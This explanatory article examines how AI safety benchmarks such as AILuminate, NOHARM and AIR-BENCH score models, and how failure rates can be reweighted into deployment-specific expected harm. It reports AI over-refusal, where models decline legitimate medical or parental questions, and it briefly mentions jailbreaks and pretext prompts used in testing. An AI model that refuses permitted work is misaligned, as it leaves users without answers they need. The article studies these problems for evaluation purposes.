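# Do AI safety benchmark results carry over to deployments that weigh harms differently?

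## What does a safety benchmark score report?

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI model responds to requests that could lead to harm. Its makers write a fixed set of requests, or prompts, send each one to the model, judge whether each response is safe, and condense the results into a number or a grade. One survey covers 210 such tests. Developers use the results to find weaknesses, and companies use them to decide which model to buy. A general safety score is a single number or grade that sums up a model's results across several kinds of harm, without reference to any particular product.

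The AILuminate benchmark is a useful example because its makers have published both its design and a long list of its limits. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium that grew out of speed tests for machine learning, built it with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tools for testing AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the benchmark's grades to support the finding that models do well on safety tests "under normal conditions". Here, "normal" means that nobody used elaborate tricks to break the model's defences. The prompts still differ from everyday traffic because they come from imagined users who are malicious or vulnerable.

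Version 1.0 of AILuminate tested English only. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) records the February 2025 announcement of v1.1, which added French. MLCommons called the whole suite v1.1 in its FAQ for a while, but in June 2026 it still listed the safety test as v1.0 on its benchmark page, with the same twelve categories and grading scale, so v1.0 is the current test for English.

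### From prompts to failure rates

A hazard category is a kind of harmful output that a benchmark tests for. AILuminate has twelve, five of which concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five more are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. Ghosh and colleagues call the other two, sexual content and specialized advice, "contextual", because an output that is unacceptable in an app for children may be what another product is meant to provide.

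MLCommons paid three outside suppliers to write new prompts. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass. Developers can use a separate practice set of the same size to look for problems beforehand. The suppliers wrote the prompts as if they came from two kinds of user. One asks outright for something harmful, and the other knows a little about AI safety measures and offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. Neither is an expert attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts. Ghosh and colleagues expect such an attacker to get a substantially higher share of unsafe responses.

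Each prompt gets one text response, and the exchange ends there. MLCommons tests a complete chatbot in a fixed configuration, including any filters around the model and its operator's standing instructions. Under MLCommons' rules, changing any of these makes it a different system with no grade of its own. In the English results, published in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large earned the second-lowest grade, Fair, when testers reached it through Mistral's ordinary interface. With a filter on its outputs, the same model earned Good.

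A score also depends on the judge, the person or model that applies a rubric and threshold to decide whether a response is unsafe. AILuminate uses several language models and combines their verdicts. MLCommons does not disclose which models they are, but it trained some of them on responses that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. It tuned the judge to miss few unsafe responses, and as a result the judge often marks harmless ones as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have seen in the scores, and the resulting error band can span more than one grade.

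A benchmark score also depends on who the human raters are. MLCommons commissioned Stanford psychiatrists to look at the suicide and self-harm responses, partly to catch unacceptable answers that an average annotator may miss. A clinic that hired the same psychiatrists as judges could get a different count of failures from the same responses.

The failure rate for category $k$, written $f_k$, is the share of test prompts in that category to which the model gives a response the judge rates unsafe. If 30 of the 1,000 privacy prompts draw an unsafe response, the failure rate for privacy is 3%. Each failure is counted under the prompt's category, even if the response contains a different kind of harm. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt whose response contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime, which AILuminate counts as a defamation failure. The category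 results therefore may not match the kinds of harm in the model's responses.

### From failure rates to a grade

The overall score is simpler than one might expect. MLCommons pools all the responses and takes the percentage that the judge marked unsafe:

$$S = \frac{\text{unsafe responses}}{\text{all responses}} \times 100\%$$

Because every category contributes 1,000 prompts, this is the same as averaging the twelve failure rates:

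$$S = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k} f_k$$

The formula contains a weighting, even though nobody has to write one down. A category weight, $w_k$, is how much the failure rate of category $k$ counts in an overall score, and in AILuminate each weight is one twelfth. Helping someone build a chemical weapon counts as much as giving tax advice without a disclaimer. A system with 120 unsafe responses scores 1% whether it failed ten times in every category or 120 times on weapons alone. Nor does the score distinguish a mild lapse from a grave one within a category, since the judge's verdict is only ever safe or unsafe. (Ghosh and colleagues list a graduated verdict among possible improvements.)

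MLCommons then turns the score into one of five grades, mostly by comparing it with a reference score. For the reference, it takes the two best-scoring small systems (fewer than 15 billion parameters) with relatively open weights and uses the worse of their scores. It repeats this for each hazard category, so every system gets an overall grade and twelve category grades.

The percentages in the last column below come from a companion test, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which measures how well systems resist deliberate attempts to bypass their safeguards. They give an idea of how wide a range a single grade can cover.

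| Grade | Rule | Unsafe responses, companion test |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses unsafe | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | Three times the reference or more | above 46.3% |

Excellent is the only grade defined by an absolute standard. It allows twelve unsafe responses on the 12,000 official prompts, and none of the fifteen systems in the English v1.0 results reached it. Four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. All were 2024 models that have long been superseded.

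The other grades depend on how well small open models perform at the time. On the companion test's scale, the cut-offs imply a reference system that fails on about 15% of prompts, and systems that fail on 8% and 23% would both be graded Good. As small models improve, the reference will probably become harder to match, so an unchanged system could lose a grade. Grading against a reference cancels much of the error from the judge's false alarms, because they affect the reference's score too. But it also makes some of the language around the grades hard to justify. The MLCommons FAQ describes Good as "the minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot, given the state of the art. Good only means that a system is about as safe as the reference, and no step in the calculation considers how much harm would be acceptable, or to whom.

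Each category grade also compares a system with the reference in that category, and the reference may fail far more often in one category than in another. A grade of Good for hate can therefore stand for a quite different failure rate from a grade of Good for privacy.

### The limits its makers set

MLCommons designed the test for "general-purpose, low-risk chat applications", according to its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. That description might cover a homework helper or an office assistant, but it does not cover a service that advises patients about their medication.

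In the benchmark's specialized advice category, which covers health, legal, financial and electoral questions, a response passes if the model declines to give advice or adds a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. The guidelines tell annotators not to evaluate accuracy, so whether a response that recommends a dose passes depends only on whether it includes a disclaimer, even if the dose is wrong. This rule is defensible for a general chatbot because it pushes people towards someone qualified. In a clinic, however, the accuracy of the dose is most of what matters, and Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover.

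The score also does not account for over-refusal, or declining legitimate requests, which is itself a harm when users need the answer. MLCommons concedes that a system could produce nothing hazardous and nothing useful, though it believes such systems are outliers. The omission matters for less extreme models too. If a model refuses to answer worried parents' ordinary questions about self-harm, that does not lower its grade.

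The benchmark is also limited by culture. A global, multilingual team wrote the standard, but they worked in American English, followed US cultural norms and held no public comment period. The benchmark treats all locales the same way. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave regional requirements to later versions. Some of that work has begun. Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, wrote Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes with the help of social workers, journalists and psychologists, because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture.

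Grades can also differ between languages. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, received Very Good in the English edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* but Good in the French edition. Mistral Large with its output filter received Good in English and Very Good in French. Gemma's lower grade doesn't by itself show that it is less safe in French, because the prompts differ and the reference system's score may differ too. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* therefore permit comparisons only between results from the same benchmark, version and language.

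MLCommons does not guarantee that a system with a good grade is safe. It states on the French results page that the tests "only have negative predictive power". A bad result reveals a weakness, while a good one means only that the testers did not find a critical weakness. A Poor grade is therefore a fairly strong reason for a deployer to choose another system, or at least to add safeguards and test again, while a Very Good grade is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

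Ghosh and colleagues report results by category because "different deployments may have different hazard profiles", and they let anyone who applies their standard leave out a contextual category that does not matter for the product. The official test, however, requires all the prompts, and its overall grade always includes sexual content and specialized advice. A company that makes an adult fiction service can ignore the sexual content grade when it reads the report, but it cannot get an official overall grade that excludes it.

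### Hazard, harm and risk

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, following the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. For example, if a chatbot explains how to get into somebody else's bank account, the explanation is a hazard. If a reader uses it to empty the account, the owner's loss is the harm. The risk depends on how likely that loss is and how bad it would be.

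AILuminate measures hazardous content in responses. Its developers state that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. To estimate that risk from the benchmark's results, a deployer needs two quantities that no set of test prompts can supply. Exposure, $e_k$, is how often situations of category $k$ arise in a given deployment. Severity, $s_k$, is how bad a stated group judges one failure of category $k$ to be. The group must be stated because stakeholders (anyone who runs, uses, oversees or is affected by the deployment) may judge the same failure differently.

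Both quantities depend on the deployment context: the product, its users, its purpose and the surroundings in which people use the model. A bank's chatbot may handle account details all day and hardly ever meet a question about weapons. If the bank wants an overall score that tracks expected harm, each category's weight should be proportional to exposure times severity:

$$w_k \propto e_k \, s_k$$

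AILuminate's equal weights would suit a product only if exposure multiplied by severity were the same in all twelve categories. It is hard to think of a real product where that is true.

Even the right weights are no use if the failure rates are wrong for the purpose. Measurement researchers distinguish two ways this can happen. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The disclaimer rule is weak in this respect because it measures whether a model hedges its medical advice, which is a poor stand-in for whether the advice is safe to follow. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, settings and times other than those tested. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a count of missing disclaimers might be accurate for patients in any country and still be little help to a doctor judging whether the advice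 is safe.

There is little evidence for AILuminate's external validity. Its developers compared the length of their prompts with that of messages from real chatbot users, and volunteers checked small samples for realism. But in a questionnaire about ways the benchmark could mislead, the developers reported that they had neither collected prompts from deployed systems nor compared the test set with prompts from a system in production. The reason was privacy, since doing so would mean recording real people as they ask for help with crimes or self-harm. It is still unknown how closely the test prompts resemble those sent to any actual service.

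A general safety score may not apply to a particular deployment for two reasons. First, the deployment may weigh harms differently. A service for teenagers may treat a failure on self-harm as far worse than a copyright violation. If the measured failure rates hold for its users, it can keep those rates and change the weights. Second, the rates may not hold. The teenagers may write in slang, reveal their troubles over thirty messages instead of one, or use a version of the model with different instructions and filters. Different benchmarks can also give different results for the same model. If the rates don't hold, changing the weights won't correct the score, because the rates themselves are wrong for that service.

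## When does weighing harms differently change which model looks safer?

Suppose a clinic is comparing two models, and a benchmark's failure rates hold there. In some cases, the clinic's own weights can change which model looks safer, while in others no choice of weights could. The clinic can tell which case it is in from the failure rates alone, before anyone has agreed on the weights.

### The weights behind a plain percentage

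Write the overall score as a weighted sum of the failure rates:

$$S = \sum_k w_k f_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

A lower score is better. Because the weights sum to 1, a deployer who raises one category's weight has to lower another's.

A benchmark that reports only the share of prompts with unsafe responses uses this formula too. Suppose that $n_k$ of its $N$ prompts belong to category $k$. The model fails on $n_k f_k$ of them, so the overall share is

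$$\frac{\sum_k n_k f_k}{N} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} f_k$$

and each category's weight is its share of the prompts. The weights are therefore equal only if the categories are equal in size, as AILuminate's are. If another test's makers find hate prompts easier to write than medical ones, and end up with 600 of the first and 200 of the second, hate counts three times as much as medical advice. If they later add 400 medical prompts, the weights become equal. That could change which model ranks first, even though neither model has changed.

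### A clinic compares two models

In a hypothetical test with two categories, Model A fails on 2% of medical-advice prompts and 10% of hate prompts. Model B fails on 6% and 3%. The table gives their overall scores for different weights on medical advice, with the rest of the weight on hate.

| Weight on medical advice | Model A | Model B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 3.0% | B |
| 0.25 (600 hate prompts, 200 medical) | 8.0% | 3.75% | B |
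| 0.5 (equal weights) | 6.0% | 4.5% | B |
| 7/11, about 0.64 | 4.9% | 4.9% | tie |
| 0.8 (the clinic) | 3.6% | 5.4% | A |
| 1 | 2.0% | 6.0% | A |

With equal weights B looks safer. The clinic, which puts 0.8 on medical advice, finds that A does. To see where the order flips, let $w$ be the weight on medical advice and set the two scores equal:

$$2w + 10(1-w) = 6w + 3(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \tfrac{7}{11}$$

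The 7 is B's lead on hate, in percentage points, and the 11 is the sum of that lead and A's 4-point lead on medical advice.

The clinic therefore only has to decide whether medical advice should count more than 1.75 times as much as hate, rather than settle on a weight of exactly 0.8. That is a much easier question, and people who disagree about the exact weight may well agree on the answer. Since a weight is proportional to exposure times severity, the clinic can also answer it by comparing severities. If it handles ten times as many medical questions as hateful ones, A has the lower score unless one failure on hate is more than about 5.7 times as bad as one failure on medical advice.

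### When no weights can change the order

With more than two categories, it helps to look at the gaps between the models. Let $d_k$ be A's failure rate minus B's in category $k$, so that a negative gap means A is better there. The difference between the overall scores is the weighted sum of the gaps:

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

If A is at least as good as B in every category, none of the gaps is positive. The weights are never negative, so the weighted sum of the gaps can't be positive either, and A's score is never higher than B's. A is then said to dominate B, and no choice of weights can make B look safer.

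If model A is safer in one harm category and model B is safer in another, either can look safer overall, depending on the weights. A scores better when all the weight is on the first category, and B does when it is all on the second. The models tie at some weighting between these two.

When neither model dominates, a reversal is possible but not necessarily likely, because the weights that produce it may be ones that nobody would choose. Suppose A fails one percentage point more often than B in eleven categories and two points less often in the twelfth. A looks safer only if the twelfth category counts more than 5.5 times as much as each of the others. If that category is self-harm, a service for teenagers might weigh it that heavily, but an office assistant's operator probably would not.

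Dominance also depends on how the benchmark's makers define its categories. An advice category might have half its prompts on health and half on tax. If Model A fails on 4% of the health prompts and none of the tax prompts, its failure rate for the category is 2%. If Model B fails on 1% of the health prompts and 5% of the tax prompts, its rate is 3%. A looks better on advice, but a clinic that never discusses tax should prefer B. The category's failure rate weights health and tax equally, and a deployer can change those weights only if the benchmark reports the two topics separately.

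There is also a limit to how far weights can move a single model's score. Every $f_k$ is at most the model's highest category rate, and the weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum is at most that highest rate. The same argument shows that it is at least the lowest:

$$\min_k f_k \le S \le \max_k f_k$$

Model A's score must lie between 2% and 10% whatever weights the clinic chooses, and B's between 3% and 6%. If all of a model's category rates fall between 4.0% and 4.5%, reweighting can change its score by at most half a percentage point. Two such models may swap ranks, but the gap between them will never exceed half a point. That gap is negligible for a small service, but over a million requests like those in the test it could mean a difference of up to 5,000 unsafe responses, which might matter to a large one.

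### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

Leaderboards in natural language processing had a similar problem before chatbots were common. They ranked models by accuracy, although users also cared about speed, size and fairness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argued that no single ranking could satisfy users with different priorities. They proposed that leaderboards publish each measurement separately and let users set the weights. Ideally, users could also filter out models that missed a requirement, such as a maximum size.

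*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a leaderboard of this kind. It measured accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness to things like typing errors, and fairness, defined as whether predictions stayed the same when testers swapped names or pronouns. By default, accuracy had half the weight and the other four measurements an eighth each. When a user changed the weights, the leaderboard immediately re-ranked the models.

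One of its tasks was to judge the sentiment of a text. Under the default weights, FastText, a small and fast model, came last of seven. When Ma and colleagues shifted weight from accuracy to speed and memory, FastText rose to third and overtook T5, which was 20 percentage points more accurate but used five times as much memory. DeBERTa stayed first. It beat T5 on all five measurements, so no weights could have put T5 ahead of it. FastText was faster and smaller than DeBERTa, so a user who cared about little besides speed and memory could have put FastText first.

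Points of accuracy and gigabytes of memory have no common unit, so Ma and colleagues needed exchange rates. They used the models on the leaderboard to estimate roughly how much memory developers gave up for each extra point of accuracy. They offered the result only as a starting point for users to adjust, and asked anyone who reports a score to state the weights used. Safety failure rates also need exchange rates, even though they look comparable because they are all percentages.

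Results can also be combined without weights. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) applied Dynaboard's scoring to search systems, but it also described a simpler method, which is to set a limit on cost or delay and then rank the systems within that limit by accuracy. A clinic could similarly set a floor, a minimum standard in one category that good results elsewhere cannot offset. If it rejected every model that failed on more than 3% of medical prompts, it would reject model B, however well B did on hate.

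Benchmark makers can also choose not to combine the results. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a test for robots that reports seven kinds of result separately, including unauthorised actions and the time a robot takes to accept a human override. They do not assume that all failures are equivalent, and they reject a single measure of safety. This avoids hidden weights, but a buyer who must pick one robot still has to weigh the seven results against each other, unless one robot does at least as well as every other on all seven.

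### How NOHARM weighs medical errors

Medicine has a benchmark with explicit weights for severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models' advice on real cases, drawn from questions that doctors had sent to specialists through Stanford Health Care. The first version had 100 cases from ten specialties. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently judged whether the benefits of each of the 4,249 actions outweighed its harms, and how badly the patient could suffer if the doctor took a wrong action or left out a necessary one.

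A model can therefore make errors of commission, such as recommending opioids for the pain of a simple urinary infection, and errors of omission, such as failing to recommend a urine test for that patient. Either kind can be mild, moderate or severe. The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowers the rating by one level.

The current version, from July 2026, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Actions on which the physicians saw no clear balance of benefit or harm count for one third. The main result is a severity-weighted version of F1, a standard measure that balances precision (how much of what a model recommends is right) against recall (how much of what the patient needs it recommends). Let $T$ be the total weight of the necessary actions that the model recommends, $O$ the weight of those it omits, and $C$ the weight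 of the wrong or doubtful actions it recommends. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + C + O}$$

and a higher score is better. This is no longer a simple weighted sum, but the dominance rule carries over. On any given case, a model that omits no more than its rival and wrongly recommends no more than its rival, at every level of severity, scores at least as well whatever the multipliers.

Severe-harm rates in the current version range from 2.9% for the best model to 24.6% for the worst. A reference system called "Do Nothing", which only reassures the patient, has a rate of 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors are omissions. Some of these are due to the list of actions, which contains many necessary ones that a model can miss. The automatic grader may also record an omission when a model implied an action without stating it. Even so, omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors in the first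 version, compared with the 64% expected from a system that picked actions at random.

A clinic could not have worked out these results from a general ranking of models. In the first version, Wu and colleagues compared their safety measure with several well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning. The strongest correlations were between 0.61 and 0.64, which leaves about 60% of the variation between models unexplained.

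Capping the harm counted per case is also a value judgment, and it affects which systems look safe. The first version used multipliers of 1:5:25 and capped the harm in each case at the weight of one severe error, so a second severe error on the same patient did not change the score. The two weakest models, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, each made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, while a system that offered only reassurance made 29. By that count, the two models were worse than reassurance alone. But no model made a severe error in more than about 22% of cases, compared with about 29% for reassurance alone, so every model was better if the clinic counts patients at risk instead of errors.

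### Can a stable ranking replace a value judgment?

Wu and colleagues got the ratio 1:8:24 by searching a grid of possible multipliers for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models, rather than by asking people how bad the harms are. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. They then chose the lowest multipliers for which tau reached 0.95 between the resulting ranking and those of its neighbours on the grid.

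If there are no ties, a tau of 0.95 means that 2.5% of pairs change order, or about 12 of the 465 pairs among the 31 models in the first version. A small change to the multipliers therefore has little effect on the ranking. The test is much weaker evidence about large changes, because it compares each point only with its neighbours, and small shifts can add up over many steps. A hospital that considers a severe harm 100 times as bad as a mild one would have to recalculate the ranking.

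If a ranking stays the same under every set of multipliers that doctors and patients could reasonably defend, they don't have to agree on one set, which is a good reason to check stability. But someone still has to decide which sets are defensible, and they can't determine that by searching over rankings.

A ranking may also be stable for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. On a grid with steps of one, moving from 2 to 3 raises a multiplier by 50%, while moving from 24 to 25 raises it by about 4%, so rankings will tend to look more stable at larger multipliers. As the multiplier for severe harm grows, the ranking also approaches one based only on severe harm, and then stops changing. It would be very stable there even if every patient thought moderate harms mattered a great deal.

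Stability also depends on which models are in the test and how the benchmark scores them. The 1:5:25 ratio in the first version was also in a stable region, though Wu and colleagues measured stability differently then, by checking whether the same five models stayed on top. Under that ratio, one severe harm counts as much as five moderate ones, while under the current ratio it counts as much as three. Suppose one model makes a single severe error and another makes four moderate ones. The first version's multipliers give them 25 and 20 points of harm, so the second model looks safer. The current multipliers give the same errors 24 and 32 points, so the first model looks safer.

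Physicians assigned the severity levels using World Health Organization definitions, and the search for stable multipliers keeps the ranking from depending on one particular number. This is a sensible way to choose a default. But the 24 is not evidence that doctors or patients consider a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a clinic that wants to know what they think would have to ask them. The clinic may also want to weigh things that the ratings leave out. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient, so an unnecessary scan that costs a family a month's wages counts only to the extent that it is medically harmful or doubtful.

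### The cost of refusing

Omissions matter for any safety score that a model can improve by holding back, as on AILuminate. Holding back does not earn a good score on NOHARM, where "Do Nothing" had a higher rate of severe harm than any of the models.

The first version of NOHARM gives more detail on the downsides of caution. It measured restraint, which is how far a model avoids recommending actions of doubtful value, and completeness, which is the share of cases where the model recommended everything important. o3 mini had the highest restraint, at 69%, but the lowest completeness, at 28%, compared with 67% for the most complete model. Across 177 models and combinations of models, safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. The effect of more caution depended on how cautious a model already was. When a different prompt made them less restrained, GPT-5 became safer and Gemini 2.5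 Flash became less safe.

A similar problem arose in Dynaboard. A classifier that gives every question the same answer gets perfect scores for fairness and robustness, because changing a name or a spelling can't alter its answer. It is also fast and needs little memory. Equal weights would have favoured such systems, so Ma and colleagues gave accuracy half the total weight.

A safety score can guard against this by giving over-refusal its own failure rate, the share of legitimate requests that a model declines, and its own weight. Suppose that model A, the clinic's favourite, refuses 20% of legitimate medical questions and model B refuses 5%. Let $v$ be the weight on over-refusal, and let medical advice and hate share the rest in the same 4:1 ratio as before. The scores, in per cent, are

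$$S_A = 3.6(1-v) + 20v, \qquad S_B = 5.4(1-v) + 5v$$

A is ahead by 3.6% to 5.4% when $v = 0$, but B is ahead once $v$ passes about 0.11. A clinic that leaves over-refusal out of its score sets $v$ to zero, and so treats an unanswered question as harmless.

How large $v$ should be depends on what happens to patients after a refusal. NOHARM's results can't determine this, because its omissions can be harder to notice than refusals. Patients who get a refusal know that they have no answer and can telephone a nurse, but if a model gives a confident plan that lacks a critical test, neither the patient nor the doctor may notice. However, some patients have nobody to telephone, and some questions can't wait. A patient who is refused an explanation of a routine blood test may lose an afternoon, but a child could die if a model refuses to tell a parent whether an overdose is an emergency. A clinic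 that handles both kinds of question would do better to measure refusals separately for urgent and routine requests, and to give the urgent ones a much larger weight.

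## How can a failure rate be turned into expected harm in a particular deployment?

A clinic can use category weights to tell which of two models is safer for its patients, but not how much harm to expect from the one it picks. It needs an estimate of that harm to decide whether to deploy a model at all, or how many nurses should check its answers.

### The formula and the data it needs

Suppose that users send a service $N$ requests a year. A share $e_k$ of the requests belong to hazard category $k$, so the model receives $N e_k$ of them. It fails on a share $f_k$ of those, which makes $N e_k f_k$ failures. If one failure does an average amount of harm $s_k$, the expected harm for the year is

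$$H = N \sum_k e_k f_k s_k$$

For example, a bank's chatbot might get two million messages a year, of which 1% ask for another customer's details. If the chatbot reveals the details in 3% of those cases and each leak costs $200 on average, the bank should expect 600 leaks and a loss of $120,000 a year. If the chatbot also gets two questions a year about weapons and fails on 3% of them, the bank should expect 0.06 of these failures a year. These failures add as much expected harm as the leaks only if each one costs $2 million.

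Dividing $H$ by $N \sum_k e_k s_k$ gives the weighted score $S$ again. A deployer who only wants to compare models therefore doesn't need $N$ and can measure severity in any unit, but estimating the amount of harm requires every factor.

The number of requests comes from server records or a forecast. The best estimate of exposure comes from a random sample of the service's own conversations. Before launch, a deployer could use a pilot or the records of whatever the chatbot will replace, such as a telephone line. Estimating severity requires evidence of what happened after failures, such as complaints or insurance claims, or the judgment of a stated group. The severity estimate also has to account for failures that do no harm because nobody acts on the response.

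Even with a good sample, exposure is hard to measure for rare categories. Suppose 5 of 10,000 messages concern self-harm, and an automatic classifier finds all five but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag about 55 messages, so the estimate of exposure will be eleven times the true figure. A person has to read the flagged messages to correct the estimate.

The formula also requires $e_k$ and $f_k$ to describe the same kind of request. If exposure counts every message that mentions self-harm, the failure rate has to be the rate over all such messages. A benchmark's rate applies to its own prompts, which may be quite different from those messages.

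### What existing benchmarks supply

Most benchmarks report only a failure rate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a justification for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. In the other 22, the levels were based on the developers' judgment or a language model's labels, or no reason was given.

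A severity scale from 1 to 5 can't go straight into the formula, even if its levels are well justified. A deployer would have to know whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2 or a thousand times as bad. Yu and colleagues therefore ask benchmark makers to state how the levels are spaced. They also want benchmark makers to call a result an "observed rate" and reserve "probability" for estimates that account for real use.

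### Counting how often people ask

To show what such an estimate involves, Yu and colleagues multiplied benchmark failure rates by the prevalence of each category in real conversations:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

This is $f_k e_k$, the expected number of failures per request, before severity enters.

The refusal rates came from *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a test based on government regulations and company policies. It has 5,694 prompts in 314 narrow risk categories. The prevalences came from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users got free access in return for permission to record their chats.

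The results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, are typical:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about four points apart, but the expected number of failures is almost ten times as high for sexual content. (A shorter table in the paper pairs the refusal rate and result for each of these two categories with the other's name and prevalence, so neither row follows from the formula. The figures above follow from it and match the paper's appendix.)

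These failure counts don't measure harm. Zeng and colleagues' refusal rate includes only clear refusals, so the formula counts an evasive answer as a failure. Many of the 1,150 sexual responses might be harmless fiction that an adult asked for, while the one failure on self-harm could contribute to a death.

Yu and colleagues write that their calibration preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence. The ranking can change when categories are combined. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus fails on 14.9% of prompts and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, fails on 17.1%. But Opus refuses sexual content less often than Llama does, and sexual content is by far the most common category in WildChat. The calibrated frequencies add up to about 2,000 failures per 100,000 requests for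 Opus and 1,370 for Llama, so Llama looks safer by this measure.

Weighting failures by severity can reverse the order again. Llama fails on 10% of self-harm prompts, compared with 2.2% for Opus. If failures in the other three categories are equally bad, Opus has the lower expected harm once a self-harm failure is more than about 160 times as bad as a failure in any of the others. The operator of a service for teenagers might well judge self-harm failures to be that much worse.

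### Whose conversations?

WildChat's users differed from the typical users of a bank's or a clinic's chatbot. They were anonymous, and many probably found the service through Reddit or Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. People who want erotic stories have good reason to prefer an anonymous service. *WildChat* reports that the prevalence of sexual content was 0.08% in ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, Haiku's 1,150 failures on sexual content would fall to about 16.

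The mix of categories varies as much as the totals. In WildChat, sexual content is more than 100 times as common as self-harm. *sharetrawl*, a public collection of conversations with Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots, has 1,921 conversations labelled sexual, about 2.5 times the 783 labelled self-harm. Its most common label is misinformation, which is not among Yu and colleagues' four categories.

With sharetrawl's counts for the four categories in place of WildChat's prevalences, Opus would have about 920 failures and Llama about 990. Opus again has slightly fewer failures, before accounting for severity. The comparison is rough because the two collections define and label their categories differently, but it shows that the choice of log can change which model looks safer.

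Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they only want to show that prevalence can change how a benchmark score should be read. Their figures support that, but they would be a poor guide to exposure in a product with named users and a narrow purpose. For that, a few thousand of the product's own conversations would probably be more useful than a million from WildChat.

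Exposure may also depend on the model. People who want erotica will return to a chatbot that writes it and go elsewhere if it refuses. The requests logged with one model can therefore differ from those its replacement will get.

### Are test prompts harder than ordinary requests?

Zeng and colleagues wrote prompts with clearly risky intentions, then rewrote some in unusual dialects or added appeals to authority to make them more effective against models with safety training. Few ordinary users try this hard to get around safety training, so the benchmark probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary use.

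Models can also fail less often when a request includes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past their safeguards. *HarmBench* (2024) tested whether models would reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of attempts that used jailbreaks written by people, compared with 3.0% when testers simply asked for the text. The model may have learned to recognise well-known jailbreaks and refuse whatever came with them.

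Filters can cause the same problem. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of Zeng and colleagues' test, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores because filters on the companies' interfaces blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Multiplying a failure rate of zero by any prevalence gives zero expected failures. That estimate would be sensible only if the deployer used the same filters and those filters also caught harmful requests phrased less obviously than the test prompts.

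The wording of the prompts also affects the scores of models without such filters. On a scale where 1 means that a model refused everything, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69 on the 2024 prompts in English and 0.49 on the new ones. Its shortfall from a perfect score rose from 0.31 to 0.51, which would raise an estimate of expected harm by about two thirds, even though neither the model nor its users had changed.

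Yu and colleagues suggest that deployers treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound and add a safety margin. That is reasonable when the benchmark's prompts are easier to refuse than real requests. When they are harder to refuse, the benchmark's rate may already be too high, so a deployer has to find out which is the case before choosing a margin.

### Putting a price on copyright failures

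Yu and colleagues also used one failure rate to estimate how much a hypothetical platform with 1,000 daily users might pay each year because its chatbot reproduced copyrighted text.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 users, ten requests a day each |
| Share that are jailbreaks about copyright | 1% | 9,845 uses of common jailbreaks in about 1.04 million WildChat conversations |
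| Failure rate | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks |
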